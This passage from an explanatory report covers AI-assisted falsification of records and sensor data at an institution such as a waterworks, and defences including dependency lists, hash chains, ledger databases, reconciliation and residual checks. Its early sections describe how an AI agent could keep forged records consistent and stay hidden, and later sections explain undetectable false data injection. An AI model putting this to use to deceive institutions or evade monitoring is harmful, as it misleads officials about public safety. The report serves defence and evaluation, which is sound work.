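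The attacker's work grows quickly with the number of records. Among *n* records there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 records and 780 for 40. In most pairs the two records are unrelated, but the attacker has to know which pairs are related.

Small error rates also add up. If the institution makes *k* comparisons, and the false data fails each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *q*)^*k*. With 60 comparisons and a 5% chance of failing each, the false data passes them all about 5% of the time. If the attacker cuts the chance of failure to 0.5%, that rises to about 74%. Real comparisons aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why more careful falsification could make a large difference. An intruder who fails to break in can often try again, but a contradiction between two records stays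 on file, and an auditor may find it a year later.

AI would probably matter most at this step. Human attackers would need someone who understood the hydraulics, someone who knew the billing system and someone who could imitate the technician's notes, all working through the night. An AI agent can read tables, free text and emails together, and could revise them all within minutes of an unexpected event. Thomas, discussing how AI might quietly map an industrial network, told Sabin that "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". That patience would also help with this clerical work.

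AI may add little to some of these attacks. Replayed readings already agree with each other because they were recorded on a real night, and an ordinary simulation can calculate matching values for depth, flow and pumping without a language model. AI would help mainly with mixed records, where a number has to match a sentence or a form. It would add little against an institution that never compares its records, as the crude changes made with TURNTAG suggest. It also wouldn't let an attacker alter records they can't reach, such as a customer's own photo of their home meter.

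None of the tests above shows how good AI is at this. Frenos scored plans, the AI Security Institute scored progress through an attack, and the reported results from Booz Allen's laboratory concern entering networks and moving equipment. A suitable test would need a closed replica of an institution, with its instruments, databases, logbooks and reports, and researchers who knew what had really happened in it. An AI agent would have to hide one event, such as the drop in depth, using only the records it had permission to change. Staff who didn't know whether anything was wrong would do their usual work and report anything suspicious.

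The researchers could then measure how long the deception lasted as they raised the number of linked records, for example from 5 to 20 to 80. They would also cause surprises, such as a pump failure or a telephone call from a resident, to see whether the false account stayed consistent with events. To interpret the agent's results, they would need to compare them with those from a replay of old data, a conventional simulation, and a team of human specialists with the same access. Some runs should contain no tampering, because staff who suspect everything would otherwise seem excellent at detecting it. If the agent's deceptions lasted much longer than those of the other methods as the number of linked records grew, AI would be adding something new at this step.

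### Covering the traces

AI agents are not especially stealthy at present. In its November notice, as reproduced by JC Post, the FBI describes ARTEX traffic as noisy enough to set off alerts. But the attack may be over before defenders respond. Speed is less useful to an attacker who needs a false record to go undetected for weeks, because the alerts will still be in the log when an investigator looks.

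Operators can also have agents work slowly and carefully. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts. In its December notice, the FBI reports that attackers are taking over service accounts, which programs use to log in to each other, because the accounts' activity blends into normal business. If such an account normally updates the depth database, a false entry made through it would appear to come from a legitimate source.

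The disguised scripts in the Siemens campaign had a similar purpose. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA list signs that could still expose them, such as a change to a controller with no matching work order. An attacker would have to forge a matching work order to remove that sign, which raises the problem of consistency again. An AI agent might be able to do this convincingly, but this is an inference from its other abilities.

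Attackers can also leave fewer traces by changing less. Check Point Research expects them to use AI to pick out the few files worth stealing or encrypting, keeping their activity below the volume that triggers many alarms. This approach suits falsification even better, since altering one figure may be enough. The same researchers showed that malware could relay its messages through public AI assistants without an account. The provider then has no account to close, which weakens one of the defences against malware that depends on an outside model.

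Investigators may also be unable to tell how much an AI did. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to the categories in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The most dangerous attackers stood out because they had an AI direct the steps and change course by itself, and the catalogue has no category for that. The code may not reveal an AI's role either. Rashid and colleagues found that software could perfectly separate the AI-written scripts in their collection from the human-written ones, but that an empty line at the end of the file was enough to do it. This line appeared in 95.2% of the human files and none of the AI-written ones, and it reflected how people had saved the files. They concluded that such results are not evidence that anyone can detect who wrote a script.

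## Listing the records and sensors a decision depends on

An attacker who wants to keep false records consistent has to find out which records are related. The institution can find this out first by listing the records and sensors that each important decision depends on. The list shows staff which records are worth comparing and which ones a single intruder could falsify together.

Official guidance usually starts from the equipment instead. In CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), nine agencies from six countries advise operators to compile an asset inventory, a regularly updated list of systems, hardware and software. OT, or operational technology, means the computers that monitor and run physical processes. Staff inspect the site, survey the network and record details of each device, including its location, manufacturer and user accounts. They can then rank each device by how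 much its failure would disrupt operations.

In CISA's example for water companies, the main pumps rank high, chlorine analysers and sampling stations rank medium, and operator workstations rank low. CISA lists databases and reporting tools as assets but does not rank them. This ranking suits someone whose job is to keep the plant running. An official deciding whether the water is safe to drink would put the analysers, the sampling stations and the database near the top. CISA produced the example in an online exercise without inspecting a real site, and does not present it as authoritative. It also skipped mapping how the devices depend on each other, because that requires knowledge of an actual plant.

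An inventory still provides many of the details that a decision list needs. *Data Integrity*, a NIST guide (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), makes an inventory the first step in protecting data from integrity attacks. It includes anything that could be a target of such an attack or help someone carry one out. For example, a server that distributes software updates may hold no official records, but an attacker who controls it could reach the computers that do.

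### The procedure

1. Write down one decision, the time by which someone must make it, and the harm that a mistake in either direction would do.
2. List the facts the decision needs. Include informal ones, such as a colleague's phone call.
3. Trace each fact backwards along its data path, from the official's desk to the event. Cover all five places where someone could falsify it, from the source to the summary.
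4. At every link, note which people, programs and outside companies can change the value, and which check would reveal a change. If there is no check, write "none".
5. Mark everything that appears on more than one path, such as a login, a clock, a supplier, a network or the software that writes the summaries.
6. Rank the links by the harm a false value would do, how easily someone could write one, and how long it would go unnoticed.

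The fourth step often turns up more people and companies than staff expect. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, published in 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, notes that equipment may arrive with its own 4G modem. The supplier can then reach it without passing through the institution's network controls. In advisory AA26-097A, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury report a case in which attackers used remote-access software on victims' modems. The agencies also advise owners of Rockwell controllers to turn the physical mode switch to "run", which prevents changes to the program over the network, so the list should record the position of that switch.

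Comparing records with their backups can fail to reveal tampering if the same login can change both. In one scenario that Cawthra and colleagues simulated, an insider uses stolen administrator credentials to change records of employees' shares and then changes the backups to match. The team's remedies included storage that nobody can overwrite after a backup is made. They worked in a laboratory copy of an ordinary office network, so their results provide little evidence about industrial sensors.

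Clocks are easy to overlook. CISA gives an asset's time source low priority in an inventory, although it notes that clock drift could have significant effects. Suppose the waterworks' database and its pump log share a clock, and someone shifts that clock by three hours. The two records still match, but the recorded time of Saturday's drop in the tank no longer fits the times of the residents' phone calls.

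### Whether to tell a town to stop drinking its water

Suppose a town official reads a summary at eight in the morning and has until ten to decide whether to tell residents to stop drinking the water. If the official wrongly stays silent, people may fall ill. An unnecessary warning disrupts schools and hospitals, and residents may ignore the next one.

The decision depends on the tank level, the chlorine reading, laboratory tests for bacteria and complaint calls. A low tank can reduce the pressure in the pipes, which lets dirty water seep in. Chlorine kills germs, so a low reading is a warning sign. Complaint calls may reveal a strange taste or colour, or a loss of pressure.

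| Fact | Path to the official | Who can change it on the way | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | Sensor, controller, waterworks database, morning summary | Control engineers, the controller's supplier, database administrators | A technician looks into the tank once a month |
| Chlorine reading | Analyser, second controller, waterworks database, morning summary | The technician who calibrates the analyser, control engineers, database administrators | Weekly test with a hand-held kit |
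| Laboratory result | Water sample, outside laboratory, emailed report, clerk, waterworks database, morning summary | The person taking the sample, laboratory staff, the clerk, database administrators | None after the clerk types it in |
| Complaint calls | Resident, call centre, spreadsheet, email to the official | Call-takers, anyone who can open the shared folder | None |

The chlorine reading comes from the town's own instrument and the laboratory result from an outside company, but the official sees both in a morning summary that takes them from the same database. Someone with an administrator's login could change both, and the tank level as well. If all three look normal, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

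The laboratory still has its original result. If it also sent each report directly to the official, an intruder in the waterworks' database could no longer mislead the official about the bacteria test. This would cost almost nothing, but nobody is likely to think of it without tracing how the result reaches the official.

The complaint calls are less independent of the tank level reading than they appear in the table. A call-taker who hears about low pressure may look at the operator display, see a normal level, and tell the caller that the fault is in their own plumbing. If the call-taker then logs nothing, the false tank level has also reduced the number of recorded complaints. The list should therefore include whatever people consult when they decide what to record.

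The list should also give the age of each fact. Bacteria need about a day to grow in a standard test, so this morning's result describes water collected yesterday or earlier. Even a correct result can therefore describe different water from a chlorine reading taken ten minutes ago.

### Ranking the links

A check helps only if it can expose a false value before the decision is due. The weekly test with the hand-held kit would expose a false chlorine reading within seven days, which may be soon enough for planning maintenance. It is little help with a decision due in two hours, unless someone does the test that morning.

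A common way to rank risks is to score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. The waterworks might score two of its links like this:

| Link | Harm | Ease | Time unnoticed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterworks database | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Complaint spreadsheet | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |

The spreadsheet ranks first, even though a false count of complaints would seldom mislead the official by itself. The problem is that these scores only show order, so a harm of 5 is worse than a harm of 2, but nobody has established that it is two and a half times as bad. If the waterworks had labelled its worst harm 10 instead of 5, the database would score 60 and rank first, even though nothing at the plant had changed.

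The score for ease is also likely to go out of date quickly. If AI agents become better at finding the right entry in an unfamiliar database, the waterworks might have to raise that score from 2 to 3, which would move the database into first place with a total of 45. Until then, multiplying the scores would keep a very harmful link in second place because it seemed difficult to attack. Scoring links one at a time also overlooks the administrator's login, which gives access to three of the four facts.

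It is safer to rank links by harm first and use ease and time only to choose between links where the harm would be similar.

### Starting from the worst outcomes

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It starts by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume also that the attacker has every password, understands the equipment and has ample resources. Under these assumptions, how easy an attack would be hardly affects its ranking.

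The team first lists events that would stop the organisation from doing its essential work. It draws on past accidents and natural disasters as well as cyberattacks, then removes any event that nobody could cause through computers. For the most severe events that remain, the team works backwards from the equipment that would have to fail, looking for places where people trust a system or supplier without verifying it. Next, it plans the attack as an attacker would and looks for choke points, where many attack routes meet. Finally, engineers try to change the process so that a cyberattack can no longer cause the event. Where they can't, they watch for signs that someone is preparing the attack.

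In the town, one of the worst outcomes is that residents drink contaminated water for days while the official sees nothing wrong. For that to happen, the laboratory result and the chlorine reading would probably both have to look normal. Both pass through the database and the morning summary, so tampering at either point could falsify both. Sending the laboratory's report directly to the official would let that result bypass the database and the summary.

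Freeman and colleagues also use scores, but they add them. Each event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria: the area affected, the length of the outage, the spread of the attack, confidence in the restored system, safety and cost. The team multiplies each score by a weight, usually from 1 to 3, and adds the results. Their worked example is a real accident in which a power failure stopped the oil pumps at a new power plant and wrecked a steam turbine:

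3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38 points out of a possible 70, or 54%

Adding the scores keeps one low score from shrinking the others, but a terrible outcome can still get a low total. With the same weights, an event that killed people and had no other effect would score only 2 × 5 = 10 points, or 14%. Experts from the electricity industry chose those weights, and Freeman and colleagues tell each organisation to set its own. A waterworks would do better to put any event that could kill people at the top of the list, whatever its total.

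The method takes a lot of work and needs engineers as well as security staff. It covers only the outcomes the team thinks of, and because it focuses on catastrophe, it could miss slow damage, such as years of slightly understated leakage. A small institution could use it for its two or three most serious decisions and make simpler lists for the rest.

### How the list goes wrong

Many organisations have no inventory of their assets. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance on how OT can build a ‘definitive record’* (2025) cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which only 42% of 620 IT and cybersecurity practitioners reported an asset inventory programme. Probably even fewer organisations start from a decision and list the records and sensors it depends on.

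A list also goes out of date. NCSC warns that long-running systems often differ from their original designs. It recommends checking each document's date and completeness, asking engineers whether it matches the system they know, and investigating any conflict with other sources. Software that passively monitors network traffic can reveal connections that nobody wrote down. CISA wants staff to update the inventory whenever they add or remove a device, even in an emergency, when they are most likely to forget. For example, a technician who replaces a broken chlorine analyser at night might install one that sends its readings through the manufacturer's server. The manufacturer could then change the chlorine reading, but it would be missing from the list until someone added it.

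Spreadsheets and manual re-entry are harder to find. A network scan can identify the clerk's computer, but it won't show that the clerk copies a number from an emailed report into a form. Often only the staff who do these steps know about them. An institution can trace them by taking a figure from last month's summary and asking each person where they got it, until it reaches an instrument, a sample or a witness. This can also uncover rules that nobody remembers making, such as a spreadsheet formula that fills a missing reading with the previous day's value.

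The finished list would be very useful to an attacker. It is more revealing than an ordinary inventory because it shows which figures would change the official's mind and which of them nobody checks. Freeman and colleagues call the information their method collects a possible "roadmap" for an adversary, and NCSC points out that harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. For example, an attacker could guess what equipment a company uses from a job advertisement asking for experience with Siemens controllers. Industrial equipment stays in service for a long time, so a stolen list stays useful.

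Freeman and colleagues still think that not collecting the information is more dangerous. They are probably right, since an intruder can work out many of the connections from inside the network, and staff can't check a link they don't know about. The institution can limit access to people who need the list and store it away from the systems it describes. It also needs a copy, such as a printed one, that staff can read when those systems are down or under suspicion. An intruder could also falsify the list, for example by changing "none" to "checked daily" to persuade staff to leave a weak link alone. NCSC recommends digital signatures and a full history of changes for this kind of information.

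## Detecting altered databases and logs

Suppose the sensor correctly reported 0.8 metres on Saturday night, and somebody with an administrator's login to the waterworks database changed the entry to 3.1 on Sunday. The database now shows 3.1, so staff need to compare the entry with something outside the database. If the waterworks took a short fingerprint of the data before the change, staff can use that. Otherwise they have to rely on other people's records, old copies and source documents.

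### Hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input into 32 bytes, whether it is a single depth reading or a whole land register. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. This property is called collision resistance, and older functions have lost it. In 2015, NIST told US federal agencies to stop using one of these, SHA-1, wherever they need collision resistance.

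If staff record the hash of a log entry, they can compute it again later to see whether the entry has changed. Keeping a million hashes safe would be awkward, but hash chains and hash trees let staff check a whole log by keeping just one hash safe.

### A chain of four entries

Suppose the waterworks logs each night's lowest depth. It hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash, written H(previous hash, entry).

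| Night | Lowest depth | Hash in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 3.2 m | L1 = H(Thursday) |
| Friday | 3.1 m | L2 = H(L1, Friday) |
| Saturday | 0.8 m | L3 = H(L2, Saturday) |
| Sunday | 3.2 m | L4 = H(L3, Sunday) |

If somebody changes Saturday's depth to 3.1, the hash of L2 and the new entry no longer equals L3. Replacing L3 with the new hash only moves the mismatch to L4. Inserting, deleting or reordering entries also breaks the chain, and the software described in *AuditWeave* (2026) reports the entry where the check fails.

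An attacker who controls the database can recompute L3 and L4 in a fraction of a second. The whole chain then looks valid, and only a copy of the old L4 kept elsewhere will reveal the change. The attacker could also delete the last two entries, because the remaining entries, Thursday's and Friday's, form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for AI tools used in biology, therefore recommends keeping the number of entries along with the newest hash.

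The outside copy of L4 shows that something changed, but not where. If staff also kept L2 and it still matches, they can narrow the change down to Saturday or Sunday.

### A tree of four entries

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines the hashes in pairs:

- Hash each entry separately to get *a* (Thursday), *b* (Friday), *c* (Saturday) and *d* (Sunday).
- Hash the pairs to get P = H(*a*, *b*) and Q = H(*c*, *d*).
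- Hash those two to get the root, R = H(P, Q).

Changing Saturday's depth changes *c*, Q and R, and leaves *a*, *b*, *d* and P as they were.

The tree lets the waterworks prove with little computation that an entry belongs to the log. Suppose an auditor has kept only R. The waterworks sends Saturday's entry together with *d* and P. The auditor hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get Q, and combines P with Q to get R. If the result matches the auditor's copy, the entry was in the log when the waterworks computed R. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries, which is useful when the records are private.

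A log of four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The operator of a growing log can also use a tree to prove that nobody has rewritten the older entries. After Friday night, the log has two entries and its root is P. On Monday, the waterworks sends Q, the hash covering the entries added since then, to an auditor who kept P. The auditor checks that H(P, Q) equals the new root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines this kind of proof, which needs at most 21 hashes for a log of 1,048,576 entries.

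A small institution may not need a hash tree, since an ordinary computer can recompute a hash chain of a few thousand entries almost instantly. Trees are more useful when the log is very large or when outsiders want to check individual entries.

### Keeping the newest hash where the attacker cannot write

The newest hash is useless if the attacker can replace it. An institution can keep it in several places:

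- **A second institution.** The waterworks could send the hash to the county auditor every hour. *Accountability of Things* (2023) proposes a similar service for smart devices. Each device sends the hash and time of every log entry to a separate notary, which publishes the root of a new tree each period, for instance hourly.
- **Write-once storage.** This accepts data but doesn't let anyone change it afterwards. Some products enforce the rule only through software on ordinary disks, so a person with full access to the machine may be able to get around it.
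- **Publication.** If the hash appears in a newspaper or on many websites, an attacker would have to change every copy. The root of a large log doesn't reveal the entries, so an institution can publish it even when the records are confidential.

The second institution should have no stake in the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail protects cloud logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon, an arrangement that fails if Amazon is a party to a dispute over the logs. A town worried about outside intruders may accept relying on Amazon, provided an intruder can't use the town's login to delete the stored hashes.

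The time between hashes also matters. If the waterworks sends its hash at midnight, someone can alter that day's entries at 11 pm, before any hash covering them is stored elsewhere.

A remote pumping station might connect to a trusted computer only once a day. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, from the late 1990s, describes a log designed for such machines. The station and the trusted computer start with the same secret key. For each new entry, the station uses the key to compute a check code that covers every entry so far. It then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old key. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who takes over on Sunday can't recover Saturday's key or forge Saturday's check code. The trusted computer can work out every key from the first one, so it will detect any change to Saturday's entries when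 the station next connects.

An intruder can still delete entries, although the trusted computer will notice that they are missing. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They also accept that no method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the station writes. Their design also lets machines store each other's hashes, so if an intruder rewrites one station's history, it will conflict with the logs of the others.

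### When the keeper of the log may be dishonest

Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the logging machine can be trusted until somebody breaks in, so their scheme does not protect against an administrator who intends to falsify records from the first day. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) treats the keeper of the log as untrustworthy throughout. The keeper has to publish a signed root after every entry, and the people who submit entries immediately pass the roots they receive to auditors. The auditors demand proofs that particular entries are present and that each new version of the log contains the older ones. They also compare roots in case the keeper is showing different histories to different people.

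Crosby and Wallach call their structure a history tree. In a log of 80 million events, it could use 3 kilobytes of data to prove that one event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It also lets the keeper delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that nothing else was deleted, which would suit an institution that must erase personal data after a fixed period. But Crosby and Wallach note that tampering can't be detected if the log is never examined, so the method depends on people asking for the proofs.

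Certificate Transparency uses such trees to keep public logs of certificates, the signed files that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false ones. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with evidence that at least two public logs have accepted it. The owner of a website can search the logs for certificates it never requested, although the logs don't prevent false certificates from being issued.

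Owners don't always check public logs for unauthorized certificates covering their domains and addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes 12 certificates that the issuer Fina CA created without permission for one of Cloudflare's IP addresses. The first dated from February 2024. Cloudflare has unusual expertise in this area, since it runs public certificate logs and a service that warns customers about such certificates. It still missed the entries for about 18 months, until outsiders drew attention to them in September 2025. Its monitoring failed to raise alerts for certificates covering IP addresses, produced too many other alerts to review by hand, and was switched off for some of its domains. Staff then misjudged two reports before a third reached the right team. Fina said it had created the certificates for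 internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

Laurie and colleagues also warn that a log's operator can escape detection by showing different versions of the log to different users. Users must therefore still trust the operator, unless they compare roots as Crosby and Wallach recommend.

### Ledger databases

Institutions can buy databases with these protections built in, including Microsoft's cloud databases and its SQL Server 2022 or later. Microsoft's system combines the rows changed by each transaction into a hash tree, combines the transactions into a second tree to form a block, and links the blocks in a chain. When someone updates a row, the system moves the previous value to a history table. It can also send its newest hash to outside storage every 30 seconds if the data has changed.

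An administrator who controls the machine can still edit the database files directly. To detect this, the institution has to run a verification procedure that recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. Vanhove (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, says that many customers turn on the ledger but skip this step, though he doesn't give a number. It would be sensible to run the check on a schedule and from a separate machine, since an intruder who controls the database server might also be able to fake a message that verification succeeded.

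Official records often outlast the products that hold them. Amazon ended support for its ledger database, QLDB, in July 2025. Vanhove (2024) noted in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL* that the replacement Amazon suggested for audits had no cryptographic verification. Microsoft, which sells Azure SQL, was competing for those customers, but the problem is real. An institution should store its hashes, and instructions for recomputing them, in a form it can use without the original supplier.

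Suppliers may also offer a blockchain, which stores the log on computers run by several parties. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports that blockchain logs offer strong guarantees but are slow and demanding to run. They may be worthwhile if several institutions write to one record and none will let another keep it. A town with its own database can get most of the benefit by sending hashes to an auditor.

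Logs of AI agents' actions are rarely protected against tampering. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed approaches to recording these actions and found only two whose logs were tamper-evident or cryptographically protected. If an agent can edit official records, its log needs the same protection as those records.

All of these methods rely on cryptography that could weaken. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards, published in 2024, builds signatures from hashes, so the hash functions it uses are probably sound.

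Quantum computers could break some older signature methods, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how to replace them. If someone learns to forge an old signature, a root signed in 2026 will no longer prove much by itself, but a root printed in a 2026 newspaper would still be good evidence as long as the hash function remains secure.

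### False records that pass these checks

Hashes can reveal changes to a log entry only after the institution computes them, so a sensor reading that was already false when it reached the log will pass every hash check.

An attacker with a valid login can change a record through the normal form. If someone uses a clerk's password to replace a supplier's bank account number, a ledger database will accept the change as an ordinary update, and verification will succeed. The old number is still in the history table, but somebody has to look for it. Staff could review changes to records from closed periods, changes to bank details, and edits with no matching request on file.

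If nobody logs an event, there is no record to verify. When entries follow a schedule, such as one depth reading per night, a missing entry is obvious. Complaint calls have no schedule, so if a call-taker doesn't record one, the log has no visible gap.

An attacker who steals a signing key can create new records with genuine signatures, as hackers did at DigiNotar. A land registry can guard against this by publishing a log of the title documents it issues. A bank could then reject a correctly signed title that isn't in the log. Keeping the key in a separate device makes theft harder, but an intruder may still be able to send the device false documents to sign.

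### Reconciliation and old copies

Many records have no outside hash from before the suspected change. If another party took part in the event, staff can reconcile the two parties' records. Suppose the town paid €48,000 to a pump supplier. Staff would:

1. get the bank's and the supplier's records directly from them, without going through the town's own payment system, which an attacker may control
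2. match each payment by reference, date, amount and the account that received it
3. list every item that differs or appears in only one record
4. find an explanation for each, such as a payment still in transit, and investigate the rest.

Comparing totals isn't enough. If an attacker redirected a town's €48,000 payment to a supplier into another account, the town's and the bank's records would both show €48,000 going out. The account number would reveal the theft, and so would the supplier's records, which would show the bill as unpaid.

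Reconciling two records won't reveal tampering if both come from the same file. For example, a supplier's website that imports the town's payment data will match the town's records even when the data is false.

Staff can check figures that should no longer change, such as last March's, against an old printed report, a file sent to a ministry, or a backup. A dated and authorised correction should explain every difference. A copy made after the tampering will contain the same false figure, and an old copy can't be used to check entries made since.

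### Random checks against source documents

When there is no second record of the whole database, staff can pick records at random and compare them with the original forms, letters or laboratory reports. Suppose 100 of a million records are false and staff check 10,000. Each false record has a 1% chance of being in the sample and a 99% chance of escaping it. The chance that all 100 escape is about 37%, so staff have a 63% chance of finding at least one:

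1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If they check 30,000, each false record has a 97% chance of escaping, and the chance of finding at least one rises to 95%.

| False records in a million | Chance of finding at least one with 10,000 checks | With 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

At five minutes each, 10,000 checks would take one person about five months. If staff recognise every false record they see, that many checks would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If they recognise only 80%, the chance falls to 55%.

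A clean spot check is easy to misread. If staff check 10,000 randomly chosen records from a database of a million and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 300 records in the database are false. That may be good enough for a national statistic, but it is little help in judging whether a particular person's land title is accurate.

Uniform sampling works badly against an attacker who needs to change only one record, such as someone hiding a failed bacteria test. To have a 95% chance of checking that record, staff would have to check 95% of all the records.

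Staff should spend most of their checking effort where a false record would do the most harm. They could check every record that an important decision depends on that day, then a large share of the records with high values or recent changes. They should also check a random sample of the rest, so that an attacker can't count on any record going unchecked. Before choosing the sample, they should store a hash of the whole database elsewhere, much as election auditors draw paper ballots after officials have committed to a digital count. Otherwise, an attacker who learns which records were chosen could correct them before anyone looks.

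### Benford's law

Auditors sometimes look for invented numbers by counting first digits. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit *d*:

share of *d* = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit appears first in a set of numbers, doesn't apply to all unaltered data. For example, if a tank's nightly low is usually just above 3 metres, nearly every correct entry begins with 3.

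Even with suitable data, a Benford's law test is weak against a small number of changes. Among a million payments that follow the law, about 45,800 should begin with 9, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 200. If an attacker falsified 100 payments and made all of them begin with 9, the count would rise by about 95, too few to distinguish from chance. A thousand residents paying the same €95 fee would raise it about ten times as much without any tampering. An attacker using software to invent amounts could also make them follow the law.

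The test can work on a small group of records that are mostly invented. Suppose claims under €100 need no approval, and one employee invents most of their 200 expense claims, keeping the amounts just below that limit. Under Benford's law, about 19 of the 200 amounts would begin with 8 or 9, so finding 90 would be worth investigating. The employee may have an honest explanation, such as a regular train fare of €85, which staff can check by asking for the tickets.

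## Detecting false sensor readings

Hashes can't expose a sensor reading that was already false when it entered the log, but checking the reading against physical laws sometimes can. If one meter shows 40 cubic metres an hour flowing into a tank, another shows 40 flowing out, and the depth reading is falling, either an instrument is wrong or the tank is leaking.

Engineers automate this comparison with a mathematical model that predicts each reading. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is called the residual, and a large residual sets off an alarm. Electrical engineers were publishing such methods around 1970 to find faulty meters in power grids. Attacks are harder to detect than faults because attackers can choose false readings that fit the model.

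### A check with three meters

Suppose the main pipe from the waterworks splits in two. Meter 1 measures the flow to the east of the town, meter 2 the flow to the west, and meter 3 the total before the split. The true flows are 50 and 30 litres a second. With three readings but only two unknown flows, one reading is spare, and the check depends on it.

Engineers write the relationship as

z = Hx + e

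Here z is the list of *m* readings, x is the list of *n* unknown quantities, and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers (a matrix) that shows how each reading depends on the unknown quantities. For the three meters, this means:

- z₁ = x₁ + e₁
- z₂ = x₂ + e₂
- z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + e₃

Because of the errors, no pair of flows will fit all three readings exactly. The software therefore chooses the pair that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. This is the least-squares estimate, written x̂:

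x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The formula gives more weight to more accurate meters. With three equally weighted meters, it subtracts a third of the mismatch, z₁ + z₂ − z₃, from each of the first two readings.

Now suppose an attacker adds 10 to meter 1. The mismatch is 60 + 30 − 80 = 10.

| | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flow | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Reading | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Estimate | 56.67 | 26.67 | 83.33 |
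| Residual | 3.33 | 3.33 | −3.33 |

The residuals are all the same size, so staff know something is wrong but not which meter is faulty. Adding 10 to meter 2's reading, or subtracting 10 from meter 3's, would give the same residuals. With more spare readings, software can often find a single faulty meter by looking for the residual that is largest compared with its normal size. But several related errors can make a correct meter look like the worst one.

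The software combines the residuals into one number, ‖z − Hx̂‖, by adding their squares and taking the square root. Here it is 5.77. The software raises an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold, τ. If each meter's random error has a standard deviation of 1 litre a second, a threshold of 2.58 causes a false alarm in 1% of checks. With one check a minute, that would be about 14 false alarms a day, so the waterworks might prefer a higher threshold.

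The added 10 is well above 2.58. If the attacker added only 3, each check would miss it about 80% of the time, although staff might notice that alarms had become far more frequent.

### False readings that agree with each other

If the attacker adds 10 to both meter 1 and meter 3, the readings are 60, 30 and 90. The estimate is then 60 and 30, and every residual is zero. Correct meters would give the same readings if the east of the town were using 60 litres a second.

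Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result, which they had first presented in 2009. Suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list c, the new estimate is

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack leaves the residuals unchanged, however large c is, so lowering the threshold doesn't help. In the town, c is (10, 0) and a is (10, 0, 10).

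An attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find such a combination. The town has three meters and two unknown flows, so any two meters are enough. For example, the attacker could add 10 to meter 1's reading and subtract 10 from meter 2's.

Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test models of power grids. The largest has 1,122 meters and 300 unknown quantities, so only an attacker who controls more than 822 meters is guaranteed to succeed. But each unknown quantity affects only a few readings, so four well-chosen meters were enough in all five grids. An ordinary computer found the four in the largest grid in about a tenth of a second. To put a chosen error into a chosen quantity, an attacker usually needed about 10 meters.

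Attackers would find this harder in practice. They need to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in the control centre. They also have to change readings from meters in protected places. Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model of the grid. They note that experienced operators may spot an anomaly that the software misses.

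Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested attacks based on the simplified model against real control-centre software, using an example network with 14 substations. The software uses the grid's true, nonlinear equations, but very large false values still passed without an alarm.

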